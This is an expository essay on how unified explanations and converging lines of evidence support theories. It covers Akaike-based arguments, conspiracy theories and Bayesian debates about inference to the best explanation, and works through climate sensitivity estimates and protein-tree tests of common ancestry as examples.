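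### Do unified models predict better?

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave another reason to favour unified theories, one that does not depend on priors. Data always contain noise, such as random measurement errors. When we adjust a model to fit past data, we partly fit the noise, which makes the model's predictions of new data worse. A model with more adjustable parameters fits more of the noise.

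They relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. In the simplest case, we estimate one quantity from a set of readings with normal errors. The mean of the readings fits them better than the true value does, by an average of ½ in natural log-likelihood. It fits a new set of the same size worse than the true value does, again by an average of ½. The mean's log-likelihood is therefore 1 higher, on average, for the old data than for new data. Akaike showed that, under fairly general conditions, this average gap is about 1 for each adjustable parameter, so we can estimate a model's predictive accuracy by subtracting the number of parameters from its maximum log-likelihood.

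A unified model uses one constant for two classes of facts, and a separate model uses two. The separate model always fits the old data at least as well. By Akaike's criterion, we should prefer it only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 1, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

The unified model can predict better even when it is false. Suppose each of two classes of facts gives an estimate of its own constant with a standard error of 1, and the true constants differ by 1. The separate estimates have a mean squared error of 1. If we average them as if there were one constant, random error contributes only 0.5 and the false assumption adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. If the constants differ by 2, the unified model's error is 1.5, which is worse than that of the separate estimates. The unified model also does worse once we have enough data, because random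 error shrinks and the difference between the constants does not.

So Forster and Sober's argument supports relying on unified models for prediction, which is weaker than believing them. The argument also applies most directly to new data of the same kind as the old. Whewell wanted to know whether a theory of planets would work for comets. If astronomers measured the planets accurately, a model's tendency to overfit the planetary data matters little to that question.

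### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories show what goes wrong when someone values linking facts above everything else. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say these theories are often unusually strong in both descriptiveness and co-explanation. They account for odd details that the official story leaves unexplained and trace those details to the secret meetings and motives of a few people.

Suppose an investigator finds ten odd details about a disaster. On the official account, each had an independent 1% chance, so their joint probability is 1 in 10²⁰. A conspiracy theory makes all ten certain, so the evidence favours it by a factor of 10²⁰. But suppose the plot has a prior probability of 1 in a million, and the full story needs 15 more assumptions, such as a forged log book, a bribed witness and a pilot who has never talked. If each has a probability of 10% given the rest of the story, the full story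 has a prior probability of 1 in 10²¹. The official account is still ahead by about 10 to 1.

The weight of 20 is also far too high. If the investigator looked at 1,000 details, and each had a 1% chance of looking odd, we should expect about ten odd ones. Finding exactly ten has a probability of about 13% on the official account. The theorist then wrote a story around whichever ten turned up. A fair comparison would therefore give the conspiracy theory a low probability of producing those particular ten, unless it predicted them beforehand.

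As contrary evidence arrives, a conspiracy theorist has to add a cover-up, and then a reason why nobody has exposed it. Each addition further lowers the theory's prior probability. But some conspiracies are real, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo note, and a small plot that needs few added assumptions can be the most probable explanation by the same calculation.

They suggest that some people give the virtues the wrong weights in general. People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. In one experiment they cite, a procedure that led people to see illusory patterns in neutral material such as stock returns also increased their belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment is evidence that seeing links where there are none contributes to such beliefs, but it didn't measure how much weight people give to simplicity.

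### Which explanations do people prefer?

If people generally liked broad explanations, we might suspect that consilience appeals to scientists for psychological reasons. The experiments that Wojtowicz and DeDeo review had mixed results. Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer (2011) asked people to explain, among other things, why Lois painted her nails in the shower. She might be afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug, or she might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, which would also predict many other behaviours that nobody had observed. People tended to prefer narrower explanations, like the first.

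That preference is mistaken if it comes from the unobserved behaviours. When two explanations have equal priors and make the observed facts equally probable, an unchecked further consequence of the broader one favours neither. It would count against the broader explanation only if somebody had looked for it and not found it. But in Lois's case the priors may also differ, since most people don't have the disorder.

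Tania Lombrozo (2007) used invented alien diseases to test how people choose between simpler and more probable explanations. Their choices fitted a preference for the more probable explanation combined with a fixed penalty for more elaborate ones. We would expect a fixed penalty if people gave simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Douglas Medin and colleagues (1982) showed people examples of patients with a fictitious disease, then asked which of two new patients was more likely to have it. People considered whether the new patients' symptoms went together as they had in the examples, as well as how common each symptom was. So people can respond to links among facts they have observed, even though they may distrust an explanation that implies many facts they haven't observed.

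### Does explaining add anything to the probabilities?

In *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, Thagard describes two traditions in the theory of reasoning. Explanationists, including Whewell and Peirce, judge a hypothesis by how well it explains the evidence, while probabilists judge it by its probability given the evidence. If both are right, we need to know whether a hypothesis that explains well should get more credence than Bayes' theorem gives it.

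Van Fraassen argued that anyone who gives explanations such a bonus can be led into a sure loss. Suppose Anna has a credence of 50% in a hypothesis, and a piece of evidence has a probability of 80% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence should raise her credence to 80%, but she plans to raise it to 90% because the hypothesis would explain the evidence so well. She sells a bookmaker a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true, with the sale cancelled and refunded if the evidence doesn't appear. She also bets the bookmaker 5 cents at even odds that the evidence will appear. Both deals look fair to her. If the evidence appears, she thinks the ticket is worth 90 cents and buys it back at that price, so she loses 10 cents on the ticket, wins 5 cents on the bet, and is 5 cents down overall. If it doesn't appear, she gets no gain or loss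 from the ticket and loses 5 cents on the bet.

This defeats a rule that adds the bonus after the Bayesian calculation, but few explanationists need that rule. Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, calls van Fraassen's version uncharitable and treats the fact that a hypothesis would explain something as further information, which can raise credence in the hypothesis by Bayes' theorem. Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. He thought loveliness is a guide to likeliness, and that we should accept the best explanation only if it is good enough.

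In *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, Roche and Sober test whether explanation is informative in this way. Suppose we know that Joe got lung cancer after the age of 50, and that records show 70% of lung cancer patients had been heavy smokers. Roche and Sober argue that we should be 70% confident that Joe smoked heavily, and that learning that smoking would explain his cancer doesn't change this. In their view, the observation that Joe got cancer screens off the explanatory fact from the hypothesis that he smoked heavily. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. If Fisher had been right, smoking would not explain Joe's cancer, but we should still be 70% confident that Joe smoked heavily.

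They use the same reasoning for priors. A prior is often the posterior from an earlier update, so if explanation made no difference to that posterior, it makes none to the prior. A first prior, held before any observation, can't depend on explanation either, because we don't yet know whether there is anything for the hypothesis to explain.

Climenhaga replies that the records are useful only because we think something connects smoking and cancer. If the correlation were a fluke, we should expect the next patient to be no more likely to have smoked than anyone else. Suppose 20% of the population smoke heavily, and we are 90% confident that there is a causal connection. Our credence that Joe smoked is then 65% (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%). Learning that smoking causes cancer raises it to 70%, so explanatory facts do affect our credence.

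But the effect shrinks as the records grow. With thousands of patients we may be 99.99% confident of a connection, and learning that smoking is the cause then raises the credence only from 69.995% to 70%. Learning of any other connection, including Fisher's gene, would help as much, because it too would tell us that the correlation will continue. Sober had pointed out that unconnected things can be correlated, such as the price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice, which have both risen over time. Climenhaga answers that we can infer the price of bread from the sea level only by inferring the approximate date.

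Others think the test is too narrow. McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, argue that an explanation can make a credence more resilient (less likely to change with new evidence) even without raising it. Roche and Sober reply that they use "evidential relevance" in a different sense. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, defends only the claim that explanatory quality is sometimes a reason to give a hypothesis more credence than it would otherwise get. In *What Inference to the Best Explanation is Not*, he objects that Roche and Sober attribute an implausible view to their opponents. Cabrera (2018), in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, accepts Roche and Sober's claim for the sake of argument and still finds inference to the best explanation compatible with Bayesian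 reasoning.

If Roche and Sober are right, consilience is still just as strong as evidence. The likelihood ratio of 1,024 for the one-coin hypothesis depends on how probable the matching records are on each hypothesis, and it would be the same if nobody thought of the coin as an explanation. Their result would only rule out giving the hypothesis additional support because it explains the match.

### Norton's scepticism

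Norton doubts that there is a single kind of explanation that could support theories in general. Cabrera, in *Does IBE Require a 'Model' of Explanation?*, compares three of the incompatible accounts that philosophers have proposed. The first says that to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law, the second that it is to give the fact's cause, and the third that it is to unify the fact with other things we know. These accounts support different inferences. For example, Darwin's conclusion that organisms share an ancestor is not a law of nature, so it doesn't count as an explanation on the first account. Cabrera proposes giving up the search for a single account and using virtues such as simplicity and scope to decide which explanation is best.

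Norton thinks this replaces one unclear idea with several. He instead divides the inferences scientists actually make into two steps. In the first, they show that rival theories contradict the evidence or carry an "evidential debt", an assumption for which there is no evidence. In the second, they conclude that the surviving theory is good enough to accept, which requires a reason to think that no better theory exists.

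Nineteenth-century astronomers twice explained an irregular orbit by assuming an unknown planet, and both assumptions needed independent support. To explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. To explain the extra advance in Mercury's orbit, some supposed that there was another planet closer to the sun. Nobody found one, and general relativity later accounted for the advance without it. The two assumptions had the same form and explained their facts about equally well, but only the first was supported by independent evidence.

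Norton also rejects the example that Lipton developed most fully. In the 1840s, women in one division of a Vienna maternity hospital died of childbed fever much more often than women in the other. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that doctors were carrying material from autopsies on their hands. When he made them wash in chloride of lime, the difference disappeared. Norton says that Semmelweis used one of Mill's methods to find the one change that made a difference, and that the idea of a best explanation contributes nothing to the inference.

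Norton may be right about Semmelweis, but his first step does not show that general virtues are useless. An evidential debt is an added assumption with a low credence, and the earlier calculation shows how much it lowers a theory's probability. Norton and a Bayesian disagree over whether we can put numbers on such debts. For conspiracy theories and the early ether, we can often say only that the debt was large.

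### Believing a theory and working on it

Some virtues are better reasons for working on a theory than for believing it. Norton quotes Peirce, who concluded only that when a hypothesis would account for a surprising fact, "there is reason to suspect" that it is true. For Thagard, analogy can similarly direct inquiry towards certain kinds of hypotheses before there is evidence for any of them.

Simplicity and unification also help investigators choose what to test. People can't consider every possible explanation, so they have to discard most of them early, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that they often reject an explanation for being too elaborate. A unifying theory also offers more tests. If a theory makes separate predictions about ten features, there are ten things to check, and linking every pair adds 45 more. A scientist may therefore have good reason to work on a unifying theory she gives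 5% credence before a rival she gives 60%, if the rival offers nothing new to measure.

The theory scientists choose can determine what evidence they later find. Kuhn points out that if Kepler or someone else had not found reasons other than accuracy to choose Copernicus's system, nobody would have made it more accurate.

People who work on a theory because it unifies should be careful how they look for evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of someone whose stereotype links several traits to a group, and who notices those traits in a person and then checks whether that person belongs to the group. That search mostly turns up cases where the linked features occur together. In the fever and rash example, a patient with both symptoms added 0.85 bits to the disease's co-explanation and a patient with only one subtracted 2.3 bits, so patients with only one symptom are the ones to look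 for.

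## How have scientists put convergent evidence into numbers?

Scientists usually judge informally how well separate lines of evidence agree. Climate scientists and evolutionary biologists have sometimes calculated the agreement instead, so we can check which assumptions their confidence depends on.

### One equation for three kinds of evidence

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 2013, with at least a two-thirds probability that it contained the true value.

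Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, narrowed the range by combining evidence from physical processes, the historical record of warming, and past climates. They first had to relate all of it to the feedback parameter, λ, which is the change in the earth's heat budget for each degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer earth loses more heat. Doubled carbon dioxide reduces the heat the earth loses to space by about 4 watts per square metre, and the earth then warms until its heat budget balances again. The sensitivity is the resulting warming, which equals 4 divided by the size of λ, so a λ of −1.3 gives about 3.1 °C. Changing λ by 0.5 lowers the sensitivity to 2.2 °C if λ is −1.8, but raises it to 5 °C if λ is −0.8. This asymmetry is one reason why high values are hard to rule out.

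The evidence from physical processes concerns how warming changes water vapour, clouds, snow and other things that affect the heat budget. Sherwood and colleagues estimated six such feedbacks from observations, theory and models. The feedbacks add up to −1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. This evidence alone gives a 90% probability that sensitivity is between about 2 and 7 °C.

In the historical record, the earth has warmed by nearly 1 °C since industrialisation, which is hard to explain if climate sensitivity is low. High values are harder to exclude because particle pollution has offset an uncertain part of the warming, and because the warm parts of the tropical Pacific have warmed more than the cool parts. That pattern promotes clouds that reflect sunlight, so it may have delayed some of the warming.

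For past climates, the researchers compared estimates of temperature changes with estimates of what caused them. About 20,000 years ago, at the peak of the last ice age, the earth was 3 to 7 °C colder than just before the industrial era. About 3 million years ago, it was 1 to 5 °C warmer. A sensitivity of about 2.5 °C best fits the cold period, and about 3.2 °C best fits the warm one.

To combine the lines of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues took each possible value of λ, multiplied its probability given the process evidence by the likelihoods of the historical and past-climate evidence, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If we set the likelihood of the best-fitting value at 1 for each of the two past periods, a sensitivity of 6 °C has a likelihood of about 0.35 from the cold period and 0.4 from the warm one, which multiply to 0.14. For 1 °C, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.2, which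 multiply to 0.02. Neither period alone excludes either value, but together they make 1 °C very improbable.

Lines of evidence can give different ranges without contradicting one another. As Sherwood and colleagues point out, if one line shows that climate sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C, it must be between 3 and 4 °C.

### What each line contributes

The combined estimate has a median of 3.1 °C and a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. Nearly all the narrowing since 2013 came from raising the lower end. The researchers then repeated the calculation leaving out one line of evidence at a time, and also with a different prior.

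| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without physical processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the cold period | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without the warm period | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without either past period | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All the evidence, different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

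The precisions of independent normal estimates (1 divided by the square of the standard deviation) add up, so we can roughly estimate how much each line of evidence contributes. The combined range corresponds to a standard deviation in λ of about 0.27. On that basis, the process evidence supplies a little over a third of the precision, the historical record about a quarter, and past climates the rest, so most of the confidence comes from combining them. The ice age gives the strongest evidence against high values, and the historical record gives the strongest evidence against low ones.

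The main calculation treats all values of each feedback as equally probable beforehand, which makes very high sensitivities improbable from the start. The alternative prior treats all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally probable, which raises the upper end of the 66% range from 3.9 to 4.5 °C. This prior requires assuming that the feedbacks tend to cancel one another, so that learning that one was large would make the others seem more likely to be small. The researchers saw no physical reason to expect this in general, but kept the result as a bound. After allowing for this prior and for leaving out the evidence from either past period or the historical record, they concluded that the 66% range lies within 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

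### How they checked for shared errors

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes conditional independence, meaning here that errors in one line of evidence are unrelated to errors in the others. Sherwood and colleagues listed the errors that might affect several lines and worked out which way each would shift the estimates.

Some errors shared by two lines of evidence partly cancel. If airborne particles cool the earth less than we think, the net cause of historical warming was stronger than we assumed, so our estimate of climate sensitivity from that warming is too high. The ice age was dusty, so the cause of its cooling was weaker than we assumed, and our estimate from it is too low. (Sherwood and colleagues reverse both directions, but the errors are still opposite.) Ignoring an error like this makes the combined range too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

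The pattern of warming in the Pacific worried them more. They treated it as mostly temporary, but if carbon dioxide itself causes the pattern, the historical and process evidence would both overestimate climate sensitivity. To test how much this matters, they gave the two lines of evidence a common error with a standard deviation of 0.21 in λ. This widened their combined 90% range from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The change is small because each line's separate errors are much larger than the common one.

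Computer models of the climate are another possible source of shared error, since researchers use them to interpret all three lines of evidence. Modellers also know how much the earth has warmed, and may have discarded models that disagreed with it. Sherwood and colleagues therefore avoided using the models' own sensitivities and relied on observations of clouds and on other tests. They also left out 17 "emergent constraints", which are statistical links, across a set of climate models, between a feature of today's climate and the model's sensitivity. All 17 gave a best estimate between 2.8 and 4.2 °C. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the same families of models produced all of them, and four out of five older constraints had lost their predictive power when tested on newer models. Adding the 17 as one cautious line of evidence moved the range up by only 0.1 °C.

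To account for errors nobody had thought of, the researchers used the calculations that left out one line of evidence. If two lines share an unknown flaw, dropping one removes the dependence, along with whatever real evidence that line contained. This gives a generous limit on the harm from a flaw shared by any two lines, but no limit for a flaw shared by all three. The researchers argue that a large feedback missing from the process evidence would have shown up in the historical record or past climates, unless a second, unrelated surprise had hidden it.

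### Disputes since 2020

In 2021 the IPCC raised its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4.0 °C, largely because of the 2020 assessment, according to *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025). Marvel and Webb (2025), two members of the 2020 team, explain in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* that the IPCC considered how far each line of evidence supported each limit of the range, rather than multiplying likelihoods. It had only medium confidence in the upper limit, mainly because the lines of evidence did not all support the same one.

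Marvel and Webb also show how much the result from one line of evidence can change with its inputs. The 2020 assessment took the ice age to be 5 °C colder, with a 95% range of 3 to 7 °C. A reconstruction by Jessica Tierney and colleagues from the same year gave 6.1 °C, with a range of 5.7 to 6.5 °C, and a smaller change in the heat budget. In a simple model, the first set of figures gives a sensitivity between 1.17 and 3.69 °C, and the second gives one between 2.61 and 4.72 °C. Marvel and Webb note that Tierney's figures may understate the uncertainty. If we accepted them and treated the errors as normal, the ice age would supply about three-quarters of the precision when combined with the process and historical evidence, so most of the confidence would rest on a single study.

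The ice age may also be a poor guide to a warmer world, because feedbacks can change with the climate. *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* calls this a confounding factor in the use of past climates. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) corrected the 2020 calculation for the ice age's unusual pattern of cooling, leaving the other evidence unchanged, and the 66% range fell to 2.4–3.5 °C.

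In 2022 the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis used revised inputs and a prior calculated by a mathematical rule to reach a still lower median of about 2.2 °C. A US Department of Energy report cited his work in 2025. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), a blog post defending Lewis's analysis, says that Sherwood and colleagues used the wrong kind of estimate for the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide when converting feedbacks into a sensitivity. If so, the same error affected both the process evidence and the historical evidence, so their agreement could not have revealed it.

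Other recent work suggests higher values. A 2025 paper in *Science*, cited by *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026), suggested that the observed trend in the earth's heat imbalance may count against models with low sensitivity. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports a 2026 estimate of 1.9 to 2.6 °C for the short-term response to doubled carbon dioxide, which is smaller than the eventual warming. The IPCC's best estimate of the short-term response is 1.8 °C. Sherwood called the 2026 estimate plausible. The climate scientist James Hansen argues for an eventual warming of 4 to 5 °C, mostly from past climates and satellite measurements of reflected sunlight, according to the newsletter writer justdean.

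Other results from 2026 barely changed the estimate. Skeie (2026) found that adding the record-warm years 2023 and 2024 hardly changed the sensitivity inferred from historical observations, because the heat stored in the oceans had risen steadily. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* repeated the multi-line calculation with a new value for one cloud feedback. The IPCC's 2.5–4.0 °C remains the standard range. Most of these disputes are about the inputs to particular lines of evidence rather than whether to combine the lines.

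### Trees from five proteins

Common ancestry is a hypothesis about a history rather than a number. Darwin argued for it from several classes of facts, but he could not calculate how improbable their agreement would be if it were false. In 1982 David Penny, Les Foulds and Michael Hendy found a way to do this. They built a separate family tree of the same 11 species from each of five proteins. If the species share a history, the trees should resemble one another.

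Agreement between trees would be remarkable because so many trees are possible. Three species can be joined in only one way if we ignore which ancestor came first. A fourth can attach to any of 3 branches, a fifth to any of 5, and so on up to the eleventh, which can attach to any of 17. Multiplying these numbers gives 34,459,425 possible trees for eleven species. Two trees chosen at random have about a 1 in 34 million chance of being identical, and a random tree has a 1 in 17 chance of making two particular species each other's closest neighbours.

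The trees need not be identical for the test to work. Rodrigo (2009) explains that Penny and colleagues measured the distance between trees. Each internal branch divides the species into two groups, and the distance is the number of divisions that appear in only one of the two trees. With 11 species it runs from 0 to 16. The researchers generated pairs of random trees to find the distances expected by chance, and the trees from the proteins were much closer to each other than that.

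A single protein could not have supported common descent in this way, because the method will build a tree from any set of sequences. All the support comes from the agreement between trees for different proteins, as it did with the two matching records of coin tosses. The test assumes that only a common history would make the trees alike. The random trees are built on that assumption, so comparing against them does not check it. A bias in the tree-building method that grouped the same species every time could also produce agreement.

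Rodrigo also objects that if the trees had disagreed, biologists would have looked for another explanation, such as genes passing between species, rather than give up evolution. That is true, but the agreement can still be strong evidence. Suppose the trees had an 80% chance of agreeing if the species share a history and a one-in-a-million chance if they don't. Agreement then favours a shared history by 800,000 to 1, while disagreement would have counted against it by only about 5 to 1.

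Rodrigo thinks such tests work best against a specific rival hypothesis. Rodrigo's example is the suggestion by the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe that viruses reach the earth from space. If comets brought a new influenza virus for each epidemic, there would be no reason to expect viruses from successive epidemics to be closely related. In 1989 Penny and two colleagues used the viruses' family tree to show that they were closely related.

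### Did all life have one ancestor?

Evidence from eleven species can't show that all life is related. Theobald (2010), in *A formal test of the theory of universal common ancestry*, tried to test this with 23 proteins found in bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria) and eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). He compared a model in which a single tree joins all the species with models in which separate groups have separate trees.

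If two groups arose separately, their sequences are independent, so the likelihood of all the data is the product of the likelihoods on the two trees. If they share an ancestor, one group's sequences help predict the other's, and the joined tree should make the data more probable. Two trees with ten species each have 34 branches between them, and a joined tree has 37, each with an adjustable length. Because of the three extra lengths, Akaike's criterion favors the joined tree only if it raises the natural log-likelihood by more than 3.

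Science News' *All present-day life arose from a single ancestor* reports that Theobald found a single ancestor for all present-day life at least 10^2,860 times more probable than several ancestors.

### Similar sequences without a common ancestor

Koonin and Wolf (2010), in *The common ancestry of life*, thought the test had measured only the similarity of the proteins. To show this, they generated 20 artificial sequences with no ancestors. They lined up real universal proteins position by position and recorded how often each amino acid (one of the units that make up proteins) occurred at each of 5,242 positions. Then they chose positions at random and drew an amino acid for each artificial sequence independently, using the recorded frequencies. The sequences were alike because they were drawn from the same frequencies at each position, although none had descended from another.

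They made 100 sets of these sequences, each 200 positions long, and split every set into two halves of ten. In all 100 sets the single tree scored higher than two separate trees. The average gain in log-likelihood was 506, or about 2.5 per position, which multiplies the odds by roughly 12 at each position. Over all the sets this came to a factor of about 10^21,993, far larger than Theobald's. When they joined halves from different sets, which did not resemble each other, two separate trees always scored higher, so the test was detecting similarity, whatever its cause.

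Theobald did not include the possibility that proteins with separate origins resemble one another because only certain amino acids work at each position. If they do, the groups are not independent, and multiplying across thousands of positions exaggerates the evidence. Like any shared flaw, this possibility limits how large the likelihood ratio can get, however many positions we compare.

Koonin and Wolf still consider the evidence for a common ancestor overwhelming, because they think convergence on such similar sequences is practically impossible. Experiments suggest that proteins can evolve along many different paths, and the known cases of unrelated proteins coming to resemble each other involve only a few key amino acids. For about 10% of known enzyme functions, organisms have unrelated proteins that do the same job, so the function does not determine the sequence. Yet more than 100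 proteins are similar across all the main groups of life. William Martin, who reviewed their paper, added that Theobald had ignored the shared genetic code and the chemistry common to all cells. The justified confidence in a common ancestor therefore comes mostly from this other evidence, and the huge ratio adds little.

Before comparing proteins, biologists align them by shifting the sequences and inserting gaps until they match as well as possible. Yonezawa and Hasegawa (2012) also found, in *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor*, that this makes even unrelated sequences look more alike. In their example, the test favoured a common ancestor for two apparently unrelated families of mitochondrial genes.

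### Attempts to repair the test

Theobald (2011), in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*, replied that the real proteins have a hierarchical structure, in which species fall into groups within groups. Koonin and Wolf's artificial sequences lack this structure. This is a fair distinction, but we should also expect structure inside each group if bacteria and archaea had begun separately and then diversified.

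*Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry*, a 2016 paper by de Oliveira Martins and Posada, confirmed that the original version of the test cannot distinguish a real family tree from a star of infinitely long branches. On an infinitely long branch, every trace of the ancestor has disappeared, so the sequences are in effect independent and can resemble each other only through shared preferences. According to Yuri Wolf, who reviewed the paper, the test still failed after de Oliveira Martins and Posada had tried various changes.

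Another reviewer of Koonin and Wolf's paper, Arcady Mushegian, suggested checking whether the separate trees of genes that are widespread but not universal match the accepted tree of life. This is close to what Penny and colleagues did. Koonin and Wolf answered that they could not think of a scheme for a formal test, though they did not rule one out.

Agreement between proteins about where bacteria and archaea join might be evidence that the two groups share an ancestor. Suppose we use each protein to build one tree for ten bacteria and another for ten archaea. Each tree has 17 branches, so there are 17 × 17, or 289, ways to connect the two. If the groups had separate origins and every connection were equally probable, two proteins would have a 1 in 289 chance of giving the same connection. Similar amino acid preferences at each position would not by themselves make the proteins agree, but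 a shared flaw could. For instance, if certain species had unusual amino acids throughout their proteins, every tree might group them together, so researchers would have to look for such species first.
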